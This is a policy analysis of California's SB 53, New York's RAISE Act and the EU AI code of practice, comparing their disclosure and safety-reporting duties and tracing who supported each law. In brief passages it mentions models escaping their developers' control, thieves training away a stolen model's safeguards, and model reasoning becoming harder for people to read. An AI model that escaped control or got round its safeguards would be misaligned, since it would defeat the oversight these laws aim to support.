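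The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency. CDT (2025) gave both the outcome-minded and the accountability-minded reasons for disclosure in one sentence, arguing that transparency could push companies to develop AI more responsibly and help the public hold them accountable when their systems cause harm.

### What SB 53 makes companies publish

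SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The state Senate passed an early version 37–0. Senator Scott Wiener added the disclosure rules in July, after the experts had reported. He said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the rules would turn voluntary commitments by companies such as Google and OpenAI into law. The US Senate had recently voted 99–1 to drop a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

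The state Senate approved the final bill 29–8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and presented it as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one. It is a large frontier developer, with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

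The revenue test went against the experts' advice. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against defining the law's scope by company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build an influential and risky model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this warning when they objected to the bill. Wiener had accepted the test to spare startups. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued more broadly that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

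Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for regulating only the largest models, yet SB 53 has the same computing threshold and applies most of its disclosure duties only to companies with high revenue. Either this objection mattered less to him than others did, or it mattered less for a disclosure law. The second explanation is plausible, because regulating the wrong models is a more serious mistake when a law can stop their release than when it makes their developers publish a report.

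#### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

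The framework must cover ten subjects:

- how the company uses national, international and industry standards;
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews these before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- when and how it updates the framework;
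- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, from theft or tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it makes sure that its staff carry out the framework;
- how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally.

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company must describe its approach to outside assessment, for example, but need not hire anyone to do it. It must review the framework at least once a year. It may change the framework, even to weaken it, but it must publish the new version and justify any material change within 30 days.

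#### Reports on each model

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which would help anyone judge whether the model was dangerous.

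Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part and what else they did to follow their framework. They can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

#### Confidential summaries of internal risks

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. The law therefore requires large developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about.

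The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff who need to see them. The law requires the office to review the incident reports that developers submit but not the summaries, even though the summaries could provide the earliest warning of a dangerous model. It also leaves them out of the annual report that Cal OES must send to the legislature.

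The trade groups opposed even this limited disclosure. They argued that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from Cal OES.

#### Redactions and false statements

SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve a redaction. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, although the five-year rule preserves the documents for a possible lawsuit.

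Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

#### Penalties

A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they cannot incur this penalty.

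The most demanding of these rules may be the one that makes companies follow their own frameworks. Before SB 53, a developer that broke a voluntary safety promise mainly risked embarrassment. Now the Attorney General can sue it. But the rule also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a promise to take "appropriate" steps is much harder to enforce than a commitment to a specific test or safeguard.

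### What the September amendments removed

SB 53 was considerably stronger in the summer of 2025 than when it became law. In July, Wiener agreed to amendments that strengthened it further. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them in an earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). In early September, legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The table compares the earlier versions with the law.

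| Subject | Before the September amendments | In the law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the fuller duties |
| Smaller models | Some rules applied to a large developer's less powerful models | Disclosure rules apply only to models above 10^26 operations |
| Updating the law's scope | The Attorney General could change the definition of a covered developer | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature |
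| Safety document | A detailed "safety and security protocol" | A simpler framework, for large developers only |
| Dangerous capabilities | A separate definition, with its own disclosures | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Exclusions from catastrophic risk | Fewer | Publicly available information, lawful federal activity and losses in share value do not count |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Companies had to publish them | Companies send confidential summaries to Cal OES |
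| Incidents | Any theft of model weights was reportable | Theft is reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Misleading statements | No exception for good faith | An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Contractors | Whistleblower protection | No protection under SB 53 |
| Local rules | No ban on local regulation | Cities and counties cannot adopt their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers |

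Removing the audits weakened the experts' "trust but verify" approach more than any other change. An independent auditor would have checked each year whether a company was following its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The company would have sent a summary to the Attorney General, who would have included it in an annual public report. Committee staff had compared disclosure without independent checks to letting students grade their own exams.

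A serious argument against compulsory audits was that few qualified AI auditors existed and they had no agreed standards. Staff thought the 2030 start date answered this by giving the auditing industry four years to develop. Without audits, the Attorney General has to rely on a company's own publications, an employee or an outside investigator to learn that the company broke its framework.

By removing contractors from the whistleblower rules, legislators also excluded the outside testers and auditors whom companies hire to find problems with their models. The law contains no safe harbor for independent researchers. The main check it kept from the experts' recommendations was protection for certain employees.

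Readers can see some losses only by comparing the July text with the law. The July version would have required developers to explain why and how they decided to release each model, and what their assessments could not show. They would also have had to disclose how long outside testers had access to the model and whether the company restricted what the testers could say. The law requires only a summary of the assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. This matters most to people concerned with accountability, because a company does not have to justify the decision that exposes the public to the risk.

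The July text also kept a weaker form of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled, but they would not have needed that ability. The enacted law does not require this disclosure.

For outcome-minded people, the changes to incident reporting are probably worse. If someone steals a model's weights, the best time to warn the authorities is before anyone uses them to cause harm. The July amendments would have required developers to tell the state when a model first crossed one of their danger thresholds, but that duty was also dropped.

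The lower penalty weakens deterrence, but how much depends on the violation. To avoid a $1 million fine, a company might publish a report that costs little to write, but it is unlikely to delay a model that could earn hundreds of times that amount.

The industry did not get everything it wanted. The trade groups had asked for developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the law gives them no such period. The July text told developers to "write, implement" and publish their safety protocols, and the law adds that they must "comply with" their frameworks. It also gives smaller frontier developers some basic duties. The trade groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it again.

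The change to the Attorney General's powers may matter more over time. As training becomes more efficient, a company could build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the earlier version, the Attorney General could have updated the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Now the Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations, and the legislature must pass another law to adopt them.

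## Who supported SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and why

SB 53 had the support of AI safety researchers, unions, children's advocates, privacy groups, small technology companies and one large AI developer, Anthropic. The technology industry's trade associations opposed it. In New York, legislators passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and then agreed to replace most of its text with California's wording. Supporters wanted different things from these laws, and some wanted the laws to be stronger. In both states the legislature was willing to accept stricter rules than the governor was.

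### The names on the list

Senate staff listed 48 supporters in their September 2025 floor analysis of SB 53. The table counts each organisation once, under its main work. AI safety groups are those that study the dangers of advanced AI or press developers to reduce them. "Other" covers organisations whose main work is unclear or fits no other row.

| Type of supporter | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
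| AI safety | 16 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Future of Life Institute |
| Privacy, consumer rights and technology accountability | 6 | Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action |
| Technology companies and investment funds | 6 | Elicit, Scorecard |
| Children and young people | 4 | Common Sense Media, Children's Advocacy Institute |
| Unions | 3 | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California |
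| Whistleblower support | 1 | The Signals Network |
| Other | 12 | University of California, California Democratic Party, Economic Security California Action |

AI safety groups made up a third of the list. Another 14 organisations were unions or worked on privacy, consumer rights, children's welfare or whistleblowing, fields where campaigners more often talk about holding companies to account. These types match the two camps only roughly. AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project count as AI safety groups, but both monitor whether AI companies keep their promises. Encode, led by young people, could have gone in the row for children and young people. Two entries, Safe AI Future and Secure AI Future, may be the same organisation.

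A second list, published by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 September, named more than 50 supporters. It included Anthropic, which the Senate staff had left out, and seven more children's and youth groups, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction. This list therefore had ten children's and youth groups and 15 AI safety groups. Neither list measures influence. A single union federation may represent far more people than all the AI safety groups together, several of which are small research organisations.

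The lists also don't show which version of the bill each group supported. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments of 5 September, which removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty. The Senate staff quoted two letters, one for the bill and one against, and both describe an older text. Some positions may even date from before Wiener added the disclosure rules.

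A few supporters are on record as backing the final text. Encode and Economic Security California Action testified for it on 11 September, and the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, registered their support at the same hearing.

The Assembly passed the final bill 59–7, with 14 members absent, according to LegiScan, and the Senate agreed 29–8. No senator had voted against the bill before Wiener added the disclosure rules.

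All eight opponents on the Senate list were business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The Assembly committee listed nine opponents. Neither list of opponents included an AI developer. A year earlier, 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

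### What supporters said they wanted

The Secure AI Project and a coalition of technology equity groups sent legislators the letter that comes closest to a joint statement from the two camps. They complained that companies were managing serious risks "without any requirement that they inform the public" about how they did it. They also wanted more evidence gathered through the law on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency rules were "evidence-generating policy", useful because nobody yet knew what all the harms would be.

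Encode is an AI safety group, but it made the accountability argument. Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, told the committee that AI seemed to be following the same path as unregulated social media. Many companies had publicly committed to basic safety testing and transparency, and Billen said SB 53 would be the first legislation to "actually hold them accountable to those promises". The news organisation CalMatters has published a transcript of the hearing.

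Academic researchers talked more about catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that AI could cause disasters in the near future and that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at Berkeley, expected the law to help reveal "signs of threats in a timely manner". Both statements come from *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that included only praise.

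Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media gave a third reason in the same release, that Americans "need to know and trust" that AI is safe. This reason fits neither camp well, because an honest report about a dangerous model should make people trust the model less, and both camps would count that as a success.

Technology founders who supported the bill mostly said they needed information. Steve Newman, who co-founded the company that built what became Google Docs, testified in July that he had never seen a technology "less well understood by the people who are building it". He said that innovation depended on information and that the industry didn't have enough of it, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI company Elicit, said the law would supply evidence for policy decisions.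 Darius Emrani, who runs Scorecard and used to work on autonomous vehicles, argued that transparency had already made self-driving cars safer.

Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, focused instead on CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. Its director, Teri Olle, used her two minutes at both hearings to promote it. Olle said that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips that large AI models need and Microsoft had 1.8 million. When Newsom signed the bill, Olle began her statement in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) by saying that AI should benefit everyone, "not just a handful of tech corporations and their investors". She mentioned the transparency rules briefly before returning to CalCompute.

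The unions' reasons are harder to establish. Ivan Fernandez of the California Federation of Labor Unions gave only his name, organisation and position at the July committee hearing, because only two witnesses on each side were allowed to make a case. The bill offered workers at AI companies some protection against retaliation, and it reserved three of the 14 seats on the CalCompute planning group for labour organisations. Either provision could explain the unions' support, as could a general wish to see large technology companies regulated.

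Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, combined both camps' reasons. Companies often told her that they knew their products best, and she pointed out that the bill let them write their own safety protocols on that basis. They would then have to publish and follow them, and public safety officials would know what was happening.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments that weakened it. The company had already helped shape the bill. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. California State Assembly staff noted that the $100 million revenue threshold in the July version matched one Anthropic had recently proposed in its transparency plan.

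In its letter to the committee, Anthropic argued that competition made the law necessary. Without it, the company wrote, AI companies "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". An outcome-minded supporter could make the same argument, since a company that stops testing its models to keep up with rivals makes an accident more likely. The argument also suits a company that has already paid for such programmes.

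Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its precise tests would have gone out of date quickly. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said SB 53 struck a good balance but could go even further. That counts slightly against the view that Anthropic wanted only the least demanding law possible, though praising a stronger bill in an interview is much easier than lobbying for one.

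OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. It wrote to Newsom that California should treat companies that comply with federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules. Chris Lehane, who ran its global affairs, argued that the country does best with national rules on competitiveness and security. SB 53 partly allows what OpenAI asked for, since Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that companies may follow instead, provided it is at least as strict. OpenAI changed its position on regulation in 2026.

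Google took no public position. Meta set up a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to resist AI regulation. Yet when the law passed, CPO Magazine's *California's Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* described Meta and OpenAI as former opponents that seemed to have accepted it. Both may be true of Meta, because a company can accept one mild law and still spend money to prevent another.

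At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. The platforms had less need to take a position themselves because TechNet and other associations that represent large technology companies were at the hearing. An association can oppose a bill without any one company having to explain to its customers or staff why it objects to publishing a safety plan.

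The industry associations had accepted transparency in principle before they saw a bill. When Newsom's experts published their draft in March, Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association praised its careful survey of existing laws, CalMatters reported. But in September the association opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. Stix and Maas had warned about such agreements, which hold as long as the principle stays vague.

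Some of the associations' objections were to specific provisions. CalChamber's Ronak Daylami told the July hearing that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make anyone safer, because "no one understands this technology better than our own developers". TechNet thought a national system would handle incident reports better, because incidents cross state borders. In a joint letter, three associations argued that California's whistleblower law was already strong and that one industry should not get its own version. They also wanted the bill to say that a developer is not responsible for a model after an unrelated company has substantially modified it.

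That last request was reasonable, because anyone can alter a model whose weights are public, and the original developer may not know about it. The argument about auditors is weaker. Developers know the most about their models, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable finding, which is why companies in other industries accept outside auditors.

### Objections to the bargain

Some critics thought a focus on catastrophe would distract legislators from the harms AI was already causing. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, made a related complaint about the experts' draft report in March. He told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see, and that this could slow bills aimed at documented harms. His group had co-sponsored three bills the year before to protect voters from AI.

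By September, the Senate's list of SB 53 supporters included Stein's organisation. The organisation may have decided that a law on catastrophic risk did not compete with its own priorities, or that passing such a law was better than waiting. The Assembly committee's later list did not include the organisation, so its view of the final text is uncertain.

Stein saw present harms as a reason to pass more laws, but two opponents of the bill used them to argue for less regulation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, wrote that the bill would make developers spend time on hypothetical risks rather than "actual, demonstrable harms". Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted states to target harmful uses through consumer protection law.

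Wiener replied that SB 53 was only one piece of a larger programme. When Dixon asked in July whether it would deal with chatbots that harm children, he said that other bills would continue to address such problems. In September Wiener brought up cases in which chatbots had encouraged children to kill themselves. He called them catastrophic for the family, but admitted that they might not meet the bill's definitions. His reply is fair legally, because SB 53 does not stop the state from passing rules on discrimination, deepfakes or children's safety. But it doesn't address the worry about legislators' limited time. The July analysis of SB 53 was 53 pages long, and one committee member, Jacqui Irwin, complained of having had about a week to absorb the material.

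A second group of critics doubted that transparency would prevent anything. Dixon asked whether people with bad intentions would care about the law. Bauer-Kahan agreed that such people would not identify themselves, but said that well-meaning employees could reveal a danger if the law protected them. Wiener added that developers can design models to be harder to misuse. Neither reply shows that publishing a safety plan would make a developer design models that way.

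Supporters of regulation made sharper versions of this criticism. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, one of SB 53's listed supporters, objected to the rule that theft of a model's weights is reportable only after someone is hurt. She called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag" because it can lead to later injuries. Woodside explained that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. EPIC, a privacy group, noted in its *California Tech Legislation Roundup* that legislators had removed several testing and safety requirements from that year's version of the bill.

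SB 53 penalizes companies for failing to publish, report or follow a safety framework, and creates no new liability for harm. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million penalty for an event that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 per life, but that figure is misleading because the penalty is not for the deaths. Wiener presented the lack of new liability as an advantage, telling the committee in July, "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill." Critics who wanted companies to pay for the damage they cause could reasonably see it as the bill's main defect.

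Woodside replied that the evidence from disclosure would help legislators write better-targeted rules later. On this view, the law's value depends on whether legislators use what they learn. A critic who says transparency prevents nothing and a supporter who calls it a first step may therefore agree about what the law does in its first year.

Other opponents said the law favoured established companies. McCune argued that it put startups at a disadvantage, and the Chamber of Progress warned of heavy paperwork for small companies. The text of the law gives this objection little support, because developers with revenue below $500 million escape most of its duties. Only five companies in the Bay Area were large enough to face all of them, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amodei gave the exemption for small companies as a reason to support the bill, saying Anthropic didn't want to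 stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

CalChamber and its allies made the opposite complaint, that the law exempted too many developers. Dixon raised this too, and Wiener answered that he wanted to spare startups the full burden. The bill could not have satisfied both groups of opponents, because covering more small developers would have added to the burden on startups. CalChamber's criticism is stronger if the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's.

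### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Like SB 53, it required large developers to write safety plans and report incidents, but it also banned them from releasing unsafe models. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. New York officials could inspect most of what a company redacted from its safety plan, which California officials cannot do.

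California staff at first described the New York bill as stricter than it was. In July they wrote that it required independent audits, and cited this as a reason to add audits to SB 53. Daylami told the hearing that the version New York had passed did not require them. She was probably right, because staff left audits out when they compared the bills again in September. Both comparisons cited an earlier print of the New York bill, so what they wrote about its protections for employees and contractors may also be out of date.

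Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations late in 2025 by proposing to replace the entire RAISE Act with text almost identical to California's SB 53. The sponsors refused to weaken the bill that much, and the talks stalled. They reached a compromise in December, as City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported. Hochul signed the bill that the legislature had passed, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it in 2026 with SB 53 as the base.

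| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE after the December deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies have the main duties | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those that spend enough on computing | Depends on revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the duty to report begins | When the developer discovers an incident | Also when it believes a threat is imminent | Also when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred |
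| Unsafe models | No ban | Banned from release | No ban, but the safety plan must include a warning |

The sponsors won some improvements on California's text. Developers must describe their measures in detail and explain how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as in SB 53. New York also created an office to oversee AI developers, with broader authority than SB 53 gives any California agency. For people who want accountability, the office may be the most valuable part of the deal, because it makes specific officials responsible for reading what companies submit. Changing "approach" to "handle" will matter only if those officials or a court insist on the difference.

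Outcome-minded people lost more. The ban on unsafe releases was the only part of either state's bill that would have directly stopped a company from taking a dangerous step. A threshold based on computing costs would also have covered well-funded startups with little revenue and Chinese developers, which generally earn less than American ones.

The 2026 rewrite removed another difference between the two laws. The original New York bill made an incident reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a company would have had to report a stolen model before anyone used it to hurt people. Tsalidis had praised New York for covering such cases. Sidhu and colleagues found that the final law instead adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury. California's legislators had made that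 change to their own bill in the first week of September 2025. New York companies therefore have to report faster than Californian ones, but the same narrow set of events is reportable in both states.

Both sponsors still claimed a victory. Gounardes called New York's law "the strongest law in the country" and accused technology and venture capital companies of trying to write their own safety laws. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step", not the limit that some in the industry had wanted. He was right that states could go further than SB 53, but after the amendments New York's law is only a modest improvement on California's.

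### Four explanations for the agreement

Both camps may have backed disclosure because they lacked the same information. The joint letter from the Secure AI Project and the technology equity groups supports this explanation, as does the technology founders' testimony. The explanation fits less well for the unions, which gave no reasons, and for Common Sense Media, which talked about trust. It also doesn't fit the sponsors' willingness in September to give up some of the information they wanted in order to get a law. Amendments had just moved companies' assessments of internal risks from public websites to a confidential file at Cal OES, and Encode told the committee that the final version was an essential step forward.

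SB 53's supporters did not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe was, or on what a developer should do to prevent one, which might also help explain why disclosure appealed to a broad coalition. Koji Flynn-Do, who co-founded the Secure AI Project, said there was "something for people on both sides" in the experts' draft. The law does choose between risks, since companies must report on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but can ignore discrimination and most harms to children. Children's groups could still support a bill that barely covered their main concern because it did little to hinder their own campaigns.

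A third explanation is that disclosure added little burden for the leading companies, because they already published similar documents. Anthropic made this point in its letter, and had called transparency "low-cost, high-impact" in its response to the experts' draft. Supporters used the same argument to promote the bill, describing its requirements as minimal compared with what companies did voluntarily. The bill was also fairly inexpensive for the state. The Department of Justice estimated that its part of an earlier version would need eight staff and about $2 million a year.

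Low compliance costs help to explain why Anthropic endorsed the bill and why Google did not campaign publicly against it. They do not explain why the trade associations opposed it to the end. The associations had less to fear from the paperwork than from what could follow, such as fines for companies that broke their own promises, different rules in every state, and stricter state laws that built on this one. Low costs also do not explain why advocacy groups supported the bill, since many of them would have welcomed a law that cost companies more.

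The record best supports the last explanation, that disclosure was what could become law after the veto. Wiener told the July hearing that, given the veto, he had to make sure the administration was "on board". Later in the hearing, he said he had thought SB 1047's safety testing was reasonable, since the large companies had already promised to do it, but that it had caused a big fight. Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, advised him to study Newsom's veto message. Billen said the September amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for his administration's partnership, and the California Governor's Office (2025) called the law "responsive" to the report Newsom had commissioned.

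It is unclear who asked for each of the September cuts. Mebust said they came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". The governor's influence on the overall result is easier to see, especially after New York. Legislators in Albany had passed a bill that banned unsafe models and set large fines, and Hochul's first offer was California's text. In both states, legislators had voted for safety requirements and the governor turned them into disclosure requirements.

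A governor's willingness to sign limits what a law can contain, but people still need a reason to support what remains. Supporters like Kokotajlo saw disclosure as a second choice that was still worth having. He had endorsed SB 1047, and within weeks of its veto he proposed transparency rules with Dean Ball. When the experts published their draft, he said he wanted more specific proposals but that it was "still progress to be talking about these things at all".

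Some of the support for SB 53 was for CalCompute, its plan for public computing power, which has little to do with either accountability for AI companies or catastrophic risk. CalCompute was the main interest of one of the bill's three sponsors, and Wiener said in September that more than one college campus in California had asked to host it. Even Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress told the July hearing, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill." CalCompute's supporters were also the least certain to get what they wanted, because the law sets up a group to plan it only if the legislature provides the money.

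## The European code of practice and its reporting duties, 2025 to 2026

Unlike California and New York, the European Union put direct safety requirements into law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the models' risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains in detail how they can show compliance. Companies that follow the code disclose far more than SB 53 requires, but most of it goes only to a regulator.

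### A voluntary code for a binding law

The 2024 AI Act has rules for "providers", the companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. All providers have transparency and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

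The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts had written it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, show compliance by other means. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code "the default and straightforward means" of showing compliance.

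Signing the code does not protect a company from investigation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

The experts who led work on the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to identify the most advanced models. The number of companies matters because a small office can study reports from 15 companies closely, but probably not from a hundred.

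### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed the code at the start. The Commission's list has 21 signatories to the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. China's DeepSeek is not on the list.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta did not sign any of the code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline to sign do not get the legal certainty that signatories do.

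OpenAI signed the European code but did not endorse SB 53 in California. These decisions are less inconsistent than they look, because a company could still hope that the California bill would fail. The AI Act already bound OpenAI, so it was choosing only how to prove that it complied. Signing the code is therefore weaker evidence of support for regulation than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53.

### What companies tell the AI Office

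The main documents under the code are a company-wide safety and security framework and a report on each model. Companies send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models.

The framework resembles the one SB 53 requires, but it must contain more. A company must define tiers of risk, justify them, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it, with the reasons.

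The code also requires more than disclosure. Before releasing a model, a company must decide whether the risks are acceptable, and if they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The company writes the criteria for "acceptable", but the AI Office judges whether they are good enough. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. SB 53 only requires a company to describe its use of outside evaluators.

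The model report must include a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The company must also explain how it decided to proceed and say whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

The report to the AI Office must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office can ask for more. This partly solves the problem of outsiders having to trust a company's summary, because officials can read what the model did. Companies must also describe how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, and report developments that could weaken safeguards, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

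The public gets much less. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. The company makes the first judgement about when publication is necessary, because the code does not assign that decision to anyone.

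| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text, within five business days of the company approving it | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Model report | The full report by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them | A summary, under the same condition |
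| Examples from tests | At least five from each relevant test, and more on request | No duty to publish |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available reports that confidentiality agreements allow | The evaluators control publication |
| Serious incident reports | Initial, intermediate and final reports, which may also go to national authorities | No duty to publish |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | On request | No duty to publish |

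This arrangement meets Bovens's definition of accountability better than SB 53 does. The company has to justify its conduct to a particular body, which can ask questions, reach a judgement and impose a fine. But it leaves out journalists, researchers and voters, who cannot tell whether the AI Office has asked difficult questions or even read the reports. It therefore does little for people who want accountability so that citizens can check concentrated power.

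Confidentiality is less of a drawback for people who care mainly about outcomes, especially if it makes developers more candid. The timing of the reports is a bigger problem for them. A company can deliver the model report on the day it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The framework has to be ready two weeks before release, but the justification for the particular model may arrive too late for officials to question it before customers start using the model.

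SB 53 requires a company covered by both sets of rules to publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessments, which offsets some of the secrecy of reporting under the European code. AI Office staff can then compare the public version with the full one they receive, which no Californian official has a right to do routinely.

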